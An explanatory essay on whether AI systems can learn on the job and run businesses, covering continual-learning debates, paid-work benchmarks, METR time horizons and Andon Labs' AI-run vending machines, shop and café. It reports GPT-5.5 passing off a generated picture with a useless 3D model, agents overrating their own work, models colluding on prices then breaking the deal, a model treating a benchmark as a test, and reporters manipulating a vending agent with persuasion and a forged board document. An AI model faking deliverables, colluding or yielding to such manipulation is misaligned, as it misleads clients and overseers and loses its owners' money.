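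At 2 million tokens a year, someone with twenty years of reading and conversation has taken in 40 million tokens, 25,000 times fewer than the model. Yet many such people can run a shop. Either people learn much more from each token, or they learn mainly from things that aren't text, such as watching faces and living with the results of their decisions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, we can't tell much from token counts about how much a model would gain from a year of working in a shop.

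The written record is also biased. Successful founders write more memoirs than bankrupt ones, and negotiators seldom publish the worst offer they would have accepted. Silver and Sutton argue more broadly that imitation can make a system competent but probably won't take it beyond people in many important areas. They imagine a model trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, which might explain physical events by spirits. People had to test beliefs like that against the world to correct them.

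A competent AI would still beat many human shopkeepers. Silver and Sutton's objection matters more to people who expect AI to far surpass the best managers.

### Sooner rewards

Another option is to reward the system before the end of the task. Suppose a developer divides the 100 steps into five stages of 20, rewards the system at the end of each, and lets it restart from the stage where it failed. Each stage has a 36% chance of success, so the system needs about 14 attempts at single stages to finish all five, compared with 170 attempts at the whole task. A shop has natural stages like these, such as signing the lease, making the first sale and seeing a customer return, though a real shop can't restart them so easily.

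Silver and Sutton think the world offers plenty of signals an AI system can learn from, including costs, sales, profits and exam results. They prefer these "grounded" rewards to an expert's opinion of what the system proposes to do. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only predict whether the cake will be good, while someone who eats the cake can report whether it was. A system that learns only from the expert can't discover a recipe that the expert would wrongly reject.

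The signals that arrive soonest are often poor guides to the final result. A system rewarded for its first week's sales could learn to give large discounts, and the loss would appear only in the annual accounts. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users report how satisfied they are, and using those reports to adjust how the reward combines different signals. This would help with mistakes that users notice quickly. But if a business owner doesn't realise until December that the discounts were a bad idea, their feedback comes as late as the annual accounts.

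### Practice on simulated people

Simulations can be reset, unlike real life. Systems trained by playing against themselves have equalled or beaten people at chess, Go, poker and several video games. In poker and similar games, they also had to deal with opponents who adapted. But Silver and Sutton, who helped to develop these methods, acknowledge that such agents never progressed from closed problems with one precise reward to the open-ended problems of the real world.

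Language models allow more flexible simulations. One model can play a landlord while another practises negotiating a lease, and they can repeat the conversation a thousand times, changing one sentence each time. This should help a beginner avoid elementary errors, much as role-play helps a trainee salesperson.

A simulated customer may behave unlike a real one. Suppose a customer played by a language model always answers messages, explains exactly why it is unhappy and forgives a late delivery after a polite apology. A system that practises on this customer will learn to apologise well, but it will get no practice at keeping a real customer who might say nothing and buy elsewhere. More training could make things worse, because the system gets better at exploiting the simulation's errors. Simulated opponents have a similar limitation. They adapt in the same way as the training system, and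 a wary wholesaler with thirty years in the trade may respond quite differently.

Silver and Sutton's remedy is for an agent to build its own model of how its actions affect the world and keep correcting it with real observations. This would probably improve the simulated customers. But the corrections can arrive only as fast as real customers act, so the agent would fix errors about next week's sales much sooner than errors about loyalty over several years.

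### A thousand shops at once

AI systems might be able to do something close to copying experience from one to another, which people can't do. Patel regards this as one of their greatest potential advantages. He reports a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that many agents could do different jobs, then send what they learned to a central model that trains on all of it in batches.

Pooling experience across many copies of an AI would help a lot when success is rare. If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, a thousand copies working in parallel should produce about six successes in the time one attempt takes. But pooling doesn't make each attempt any shorter. If a thousand copies each open a shop in January, a full year of accounts won't be available until the next January. At the same success rate, about 994 of the shops will also have failed at someone's expense. And if every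 copy starts with the same bad habit, the results will be less varied and less informative than those from a thousand different people.

Patel also expects diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants might each learn a great deal on the job, the next thousand less, and the millionth almost nothing that the others missed. He suspects the gains follow a power law, in which each further improvement requires multiplying the number of copies. Local knowledge is especially hard to pool, because knowing the habits of customers on one street may be useless on another. When knowledge would transfer, a client may object to an AI worker taking it to a competitor.

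### Can AI learn on the job?

The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. Most language models lack it in an important sense, because their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same after release. A user can teach a model something during a conversation, but the lesson lasts only while it remains in the model's context, the text the model can draw on as it writes.

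In June 2025, Patel called this a huge bottleneck. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student play until her first mistake, then sending her away and giving the next student written notes to play from. Patel found that a model helping with an essay became useful after he had rewritten a few of its paragraphs, but lost that understanding when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem. After Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code condensed its history, it would often undo an improvement it had worked out with Patel, because the summary left out the reason for it.

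Patel gave even odds that AI would be able to learn any office job as easily as a person does by 2032. In December 2025 he expected early versions within a year but thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. Silver and Sutton are more optimistic. They want agents to learn from continuous "streams" of experience that last for years, and they think existing technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left Google DeepMind to pursue the idea at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, with reported seed funding of about $1 billion. The funding shows investor interest but doesn't show that the approach works outside games and mathematics.

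The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that language models will ever get there. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he gives the example of founding a company and growing it to $1 billion in annual revenue with no human help. He thinks this will take a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. Nobody has to redesign the brain before someone can take up industrial design, and Byrnes expects the same of future AI, which would simply work out each new job for itself. (He also expects it to arrive suddenly, which is a separate claim about takeoff.)

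The human brain proves that some learning algorithm can master business, but even a young manager has needed a couple of decades among other people to learn. An artificial brain might think much faster, and its owners could copy it once it had learned, but it would still have to wait as long as a person would to find out whether its first customers would come back.

Byrnes explains his doubts about language models with a thought experiment in the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). A model is trained only on text from before linear algebra existed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't answer difficult questions that go beyond the books. Its weights never change, so it has to make sense of the whole unfamiliar subject again for each token, in a limited number of processing steps. A person who studies for weeks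 changes her brain, so pages that were once gibberish become easy.

One commenter replied that a model can write explanations for itself as it goes, and that reinforcement learning could teach it which explanations help. Byrnes answered that the model would understand its own notes no better than the textbooks. Another commenter pointed to a method from the company Sakana AI in which a second network converts what a model has read directly into changes to the model's weights, but Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning either. As he says, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment.

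Even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra, a new shopkeeper mostly needs facts, such as who pays late and which street floods, rather than concepts that nobody has written about. Language models may be able to learn such facts from notes. His argument is a bigger concern in a large old firm, where every custom depends on several others. Byrnes thinks models already struggle with software projects that are peculiar and complicated in this way.

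### Experiments in 2026

Several groups have measured how much AI systems improve with experience while their weights stay fixed. A system that does well late in a series of tasks may have been good from the start, so the best tests compare it with an identical system that starts each task without experience of the earlier ones.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much AI systems gain from experience in six fields, including sales forecasting, database work and poker. In the database task, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar set of product reviews with confusing labels. It may make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The gain from experience is measured as a share of the possible improvement. If a system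 scores 40 out of 100 when it starts afresh and 55 with its memory, it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in context, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead, which fits Patel's complaint about summaries. But GPT-5.4 gained about 20% with either its full history or a memory tool that stores selected facts. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback.

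The results varied greatly by field. Sales forecasting, the task closest to shopkeeping, showed some of the clearest learning. The best system improved by the third round, and Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible gain. In poker, where the system was supposed to learn its opponents' strategies, the best system showed almost no gain. Luck with the cards may have hidden some learning, but poker is the kind of task where other players' behaviour matters most.

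*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare. Working through the tasks in order, with feedback after each, improved results in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field. Averaged over two models and three fields, scores rose from about 0.47 without experience to 0.57 with it, whether or not the models wrote down reusable skills. Some of this improvement may come from learning how to format answers for the grader. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86% on questions that required an exact match, but only from 0.40 to 0.52 on open-ended ones.

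The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests work that more closely resembles a career. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 sequences of five assignments each, set in 89 occupations, with later assignments building on earlier ones. To pass an assignment and reach the next, an agent must meet every item on a checklist that averages 27 items. The best system, Claude Code with the Opus 5 model, passed 47.7% of the assignments when it could revise its work once after feedback. It completed 28 of the 120 sequences.

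Moderate failure rates compound quickly over a sequence of assignments. Opus 5 passed 86% of first assignments, then 66%, 69%, 85% and 70% of the assignments it reached at the next four levels. It finished 23% of sequences, which is equivalent to passing about 75% of assignments at each level. Its pass rate didn't rise steadily as it gained experience, though the later assignments also had longer checklists. The exam team didn't compare these results with those of a system whose memory they erased before each sequence, so the scores don't isolate the effect of learning.

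In all three studies, a grader gave feedback soon after the work, and no customer or supplier had months to change their mind about the AI. None of the studies updated the models' weights either, so they don't test the kind of learning that Byrnes considers essential.

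## How much paid work can AI systems complete on their own?

Commissioned work should be easier for AI systems than running a shop, because the client has already decided what is needed and can judge the result on delivery. Tests of such work measure how much AI systems can do once a person has defined the task.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from old projects that they bought from experienced freelancers, mostly on the website Upwork, for an average of $41 each (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The index contains 240 projects, each with a brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished product. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The projects took the professionals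 28.9 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours, and the average price of the original work was $633.

An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must return a finished product without asking any questions. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as satisfying the brief at least as well. They forgive a small flaw in the AI's work if the professional's has a similar one. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

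When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. These were cheaper than average, having cost $1,720 together, about 1.2% of the $143,991 for the whole set. The evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and some houses looked different from one picture to the next. The agents did best at audio editing, images such as logos, report writing and interactive charts.

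Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their scores were accurate. When nearly all the work is bad, evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The audits are stronger evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success. They also judged a random sample of 50 projects themselves and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed.

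### Why the score rose to 16%

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported automation rates of 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* had reported 16.1% for Fable 5. According to The Decoder, evaluators could judge only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The lower figure may include projects judged later, since 35 successes out of 218 would give 16.1% and 38 out of 240 would give 15.8%. Even if Fable 5 had failed every missing project, it would have scored 14.6%.

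With 240 projects, a score near 16% has a standard error of a little over two percentage points. Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is therefore probably real, but Opus 4.8's five-project lead over GPT-5.5 could easily be luck.

The models also had much more help than the agents tested at launch. In 2025, agents that could operate a desktop had a default limit of one hour per session, and the average attempt cost $2.34. By July 2026, each model had up to 24 hours and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, plus a powerful graphics chip if the project needed one. The models ran inside Claude Code or OpenAI's equivalent, Codex, with an added tool for clicking and typing in other software. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more per token.

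A second agent checked the work by opening the files, taking screenshots and comparing the results with the brief. It sent the work back for revision until it approved the result or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this review especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

Better models probably account for a good part of the rise, but it is hard to say exactly how much because the July results don't include an older model in the new set-up. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of three tests of paid work for Epoch AI, says that the developers had already added software and extended the time limit before they tested Opus 4.5. That model still scored only 3.75%, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, so extra time and software were not enough by themselves. Fable 5 also scored almost twice as much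 as Opus 4.8 in the same programming agent, though with three times the budget.

A 15.8% success rate may be worth less to a client than it seems. Suppose a client lets the AI try every project first and hires a professional whenever it fails. If the successes were spread evenly across cheap and expensive projects, the client would save about $100 per project in professional fees. Each attempt by Fable 5 could cost up to $150, and someone would still have to check the result. The average cost per attempt isn't public, so the client might have come out slightly ahead or behind. Cheaper models would quickly improve the client's savings, even with the same success rate.

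No scores for newer models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, seem to have come out since July. The best score roughly quadrupled between February and July, so the 16% figure is probably out of date.

### Why people still do the judging

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI judge. The judge opened both products in the appropriate software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The developers adjusted the judge's strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four earlier models, as human evaluators had. They then gave it work from two newer models.

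| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it made GPT-5.5 look almost three times as successful as it was. One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which a professional would produce from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator and delivered it with a crude, malformed 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model and look around inside it to notice the flaws, and current agents are particularly bad at operating the software this requires.

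This matters for training as well as testing. If developers rewarded a system whenever an AI judge approved its work, they could end up teaching it to fake bathrooms. The same weakness limits the critic agent, which can only send work back for faults it can find.

### Why other tests gave much higher scores

In February 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, while the best score on OpenAI's GDPval, another test of economically valuable work, was 74%. The best score on a third test, Mercor's APEX-Agents, was in between. Brand and Burnham compare how the three tests work.

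| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 240 | 480 | 1,320 |
| Source | Past freelance projects | Tasks that bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote for the test | Tasks that experts in 44 occupations wrote for the test |
| Typical product | Videos, designs, 3D models | Short written answers | Documents and spreadsheets |
| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
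| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grading | People compare the work with a professional's | An AI model checks it against a list of facts | People compare the work with a professional's |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

The type of product probably affects these scores more than task length does. Task length doesn't explain why GDPval has the highest score, since APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks. GDPval mostly calls for research and writing, which language models do well, while the Remote Labor Index calls for sound, images and 3D objects. Mazeika and colleagues also left content writing and related categories out of the index because AI could already do many of those projects, so a broader sample of freelance work would have given a higher score.

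APEX-Agents is harder than GDPval partly because it used language models to help make its tasks more difficult. Brand and Burnham can't tell how far this moved the tasks away from ordinary work. The agent also has to find the relevant files in a folder full of duplicates and other clients' half-finished projects, whereas GDPval provides only relevant files. In one APEX-Agents task, the agent must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, and the folder also contains files about an unrelated client and non-European privacy laws.

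Some of the low scores may reflect poor tools. APEX-Agents gives models 79 tools, many of which only wrap ordinary programming tools that the models can already use. On the Remote Labor Index, agents work in Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run, so they have to use free alternatives. GDPval has a flaw that can raise scores instead, because about 5% of its tasks ask for a forecast or plan for a period that is now over, and an agent with web access can look up what happened.

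On GDPval's short, clearly described office tasks, evaluators preferred the best system's work to an experienced professional's more than twice as often as the reverse. That system, GPT-5.2 Pro, won on 60% of tasks, tied on 14% and lost on 26%, so it won or tied on 74%. If two equally good professionals also tied 14% of the time, each would win or tie on 57%. The Remote Labor Index also compares AI's work with one professional's finished work, so even a second good freelancer might not score 100%.

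The Remote Labor Index score has since risen from 4% to about 16%. The 74% and 30% figures are still from February, and newer models have replaced the ones tested. GDPval in particular had little room left to measure progress.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress on long tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each AI system, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve can be written as

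p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, p(t) is the system's chance of success and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. If h is 10 hours and b is 1, the system has an 80% chance on tasks that take a person 2.5 hours, so 2.5 hours is its 80% time horizon. On 40-hour tasks it has a 20% chance.

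A 10-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the system itself may take less time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer or new employee would be, so someone who already knew the code would often be quicker.

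A model that has a 50% average success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed at some of them every time and fail at others every time. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

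Time horizons have grown so fast that METR has struggled to measure them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave time horizons of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could complete nearly every task in the test. In May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

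In November 2026, METR released *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year.

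The growth rate is better established than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the estimates of human time were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, correcting them would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

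Each doubling of the time horizon may also represent a different amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rose more steadily with the logarithm of human time, so comparisons between recent models are more reliable than comparisons with models from several years ago.

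### Messier work

METR designs most of its tasks so that a computer can check the answer, and it acknowledges that most jobs are not like that. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that agents' results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. For example, code can pass every automatic test and still be too confusing for a colleague to maintain.

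The November update includes two tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The other was to score philosophical arguments, which models did worse than people. Two tasks are not much evidence, and METR's researchers may judge test designs unusually strictly. Still, some of the models that failed at these tasks can finish a week of programming.

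The results are also more modest when people give AI their own work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes figures that OpenAI published about its own researchers in *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

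Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such figures undermine forecasts based on METR's trend. An extrapolation from METR's results gave the best models an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. The ratio is 33 in a fairer comparison, which estimates time horizons for the models OpenAI's staff were using.

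Even a ratio of 33 is a reason not to treat METR's time horizons as the length of job an employer can hand over. But part of the difference may come from how people measure task length. A researcher who knows the code well might need 20 minutes for something that would take METR's contractors several hours, so the same task would be rated much shorter inside OpenAI. Employees may also delegate vague or impossible tasks, as Naam's critics have pointed out, whereas METR tries to make its tasks clear.

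If the 12-minute estimate is right, success inside OpenAI fell only from 80% to 46% as tasks became 10 to 20 times longer, so something other than length must determine many of the outcomes. When the Center for AI Safety grouped Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken professionals, success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the projects got longer.

This makes sense given why many of the projects take people so long. Brand and Burnham's examples include 60 hours for a model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and 30 hours for a musical arrangement. They suspect much of this time goes on fiddly details, and a computer may be able to produce many such details in minutes. But AI systems still can't transcribe music well or play-test a fast video game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly. In programming, the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard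 it is for AI, but we can't use it to predict when AI will be able to do a month's work in every occupation.

### What the brief leaves out

All three tests of paid work give the agent a fixed set of instructions and grade what it sends back, so the agent can't discover halfway through that the client wanted something else. One GDPval task is to prepare a price quotation for a customer of a medical equipment manufacturer, using a spreadsheet of prices and international standards. The evaluators see only the quotation, but a real account manager might also have to guess how much the customer is willing to pay, respond to a rival's cheaper offer and decide whether a discount now would win larger orders later.

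The Remote Labor Index removes more of these problems. Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories of work that require dealing with clients, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also excluded open-ended contracts and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions were sensible for a test that has to be repeatable, but they also removed most of what distinguishes real-world competence from skilled production. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, mainly visual and audio work.

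A low score on the index is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks social or commercial judgment. An agent that can't operate a 3D design program will fail the ring project even if it understands the customer well. If developers fixed that weakness, the score could rise a lot without any improvement in judgment. It might also rise if the agents could ask questions or show the client a draft, as a human freelancer can, instead of guessing what the client wants.

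A high score on the index would show that AI could carry out a large range of commissions, which would matter a great deal economically. Brand and Burnham expect people's jobs to shift towards planning, delegating and checking, as programmers' jobs already have. But freelancers also have to find clients, agree prices and sometimes explain that the brief is a bad idea. The index doesn't measure these skills, so an AI system could score 100% without any of them, or might already be good at them all. Experiments in which AI systems run actual shops are more informative about this.

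On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5's faked bathroom picture counts as one failed project out of 240, the same as an honest but clumsy drawing would. The fake would matter much more in a lasting relationship with a client. A client who hired builders based on the picture, then discovered that the 3D model behind it was useless, would probably never hire the designer again and might warn others.

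## Can AI systems run a business?

A shop manager has to work out what needs doing without a brief, and a promise made in March can still cause trouble in June. Since early 2025, a few groups have tested how well AI agents cope with running businesses. Most of these experiments come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023 by Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund. IntuitionLabs describes the start-up's aim as preparing for a future in which AI agents run entire businesses with no people in the loop. Andon Labs benefits from the attention, and in September 2026 it opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform on which it runs its own AI businesses. But it has been quite open about how much money its agents lose.

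### A simulated year

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent receives $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and its score is its bank balance after one simulated year. The agent searches for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine from a storeroom and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change a deal after agreeing to it. Others deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the agent has tools for keeping notes and setting reminders.

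In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average balance, at about $8,000. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached $15,515. A straight line through the successive records rises by $822 a month and fits them closely, though records can only go up, which makes a close fit more likely. According to Andon Labs, the best models keep working at a steady rate all year and find good prices by bargaining persistently or looking for another supplier.

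The usual human comparison is calculated rather than measured. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in the year, which Epoch AI presents as what a strong human strategy could reach. GPT-6 Astra's balance is about a quarter of that, and if the record rose by $822 a month, it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. But Andon Labs designed the simulation and knew how it worked, so a skilled person playing for the first time might fall well short of its estimate. The original, simpler Vending-Bench included one human player, and Aigazine reports that the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking finished ahead of that person.

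The balances also leave out the cost of running the models. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year cost $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, which finished with $14,428. If we subtract the fees and the starting money, Astra made about $14,200 and Sol about $13,800. With five or six runs each, that gap is too small to mean much.

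AI systems running vending machines made less money when they competed. When GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 ran machines at the same location, Sol's average balance was 27% lower than when it operated alone, Grok's was 25% lower and Opus's was 12% lower. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes an earlier contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals but soon sold below it.

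Some models now recognise the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. It recalled from the published paper on the benchmark that every product had a reference price, a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. We can't tell how much its suspicions contributed to the weak bargaining and small orders, so its rank is a poor guide to how it would trade in a real shop.

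### An office fridge and a newsroom

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI agent run a real shop, a fridge and some baskets of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and was nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and took requests from staff on Slack. Andon Labs' employees did the physical work. According to Anthropic's report, *Project Vend* (2025), the business started with about $1,000 and lost more than a fifth of it.

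Staff talked Claudius into many discounts. When someone pointed out that almost all its customers were Anthropic employees, it announced an end to the employee discount, then brought the discount back within days. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost about $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

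The second phase, later in 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. Anthropic gave Claudius better records of costs and customers, and added a second agent as chief executive to set targets and control discounts. Loss-making weeks became rare. The AI chief executive doesn't seem to have contributed much to this, because it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thought it helped more to make Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Since the models, tools and procedures all changed together, we can't say how much each helped.

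Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counted seven such machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The best-known trial came a few months later, when Anthropic and Andon Labs put one in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters "systematically manipulated" the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. It took one reporter more than a hundred messages to convince the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine. After the organisers added an AI chief executive there too, the staff got round it with a forged document from an imaginary board of directors.

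The newsroom trial tested how well the agent resisted determined attack. Few people would send a snack machine a hundred messages to save two dollars, but somebody will if the machine can be persuaded to give away a games console, as this one was. An agent in charge of larger sums would attract many more such attempts.

In the AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage started in April 2025, AI agents have pursued open-ended goals other than trade while the public watches. Each agent has a computer, and they share a group chat. In the first month, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity. This is weak evidence of fundraising skill, because viewers could send the agents advice and an appeal run by AI agents was a novelty.

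### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, run by an AI agent called Luna. The set-up was deliberately minimal, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Andon Labs leased the premises for three years, gave Luna $100,000, internet access and a company card, and told it to open a shop there and run it profitably. Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sees the shop through security cameras. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop sells books, candles, games, prints and branded merchandise.

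At first Luna made some of the mistakes of an inexperienced owner. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that it got staff schedules wrong and placed large, unnecessary orders, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) also reported excessive ordering. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Good Morning America reported that it had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth, while the rent was around $7,500 a month. If half of each item's price is left after paying for the goods, the shop needs sales of $15,000 a month to cover the rent alone.

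The shop had made sales but no profit by August. In September, a reporter for the news site SFGate, quoted by Slashdot, found that the original $100,000 was down to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The $40,000 drop doesn't measure the shop's loss. Five months' rent and the early stock orders would come to more than $50,000, before wages and AI fees, so either sales covered the difference or Andon Labs paid some of the bills from another account. The unsold candles also have some value, though perhaps less than Luna paid for them.

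The SFGate reporter was the only customer in the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell him a can of Olipop soda, so he had to order it from Luna by phone. Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. When a reporter from the magazine IEEE Spectrum spoke to the clerk, two people had come in during the first hour of the shift, and both had taken free pins and stickers and left without buying anything. Andon Market advertises 56 opening hours a week, so its rent is about $31 per opening hour.

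Luna's record as an employer is mixed. The clerk called it a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. But Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster in photographs and asked him to pick it up. Another employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but took no further action, because it had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs then told it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the decision. Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

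### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini, reportedly version 3.1 Pro. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that works like a chief executive, with other agents under it that handle purchasing, customer messages and deliveries. The lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed applicants by phone and made the job offers.

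In its first week of stocking the café, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how the baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

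A barista told AFP that the pay was good but that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, forgot holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. The coffee shop gets 50 to 80 customers a day, according to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop*, which carries the AFP story. One visitor quoted by Business Today (2026) thought the avocado toast was very good but had walked past the badly signed entrance twice.

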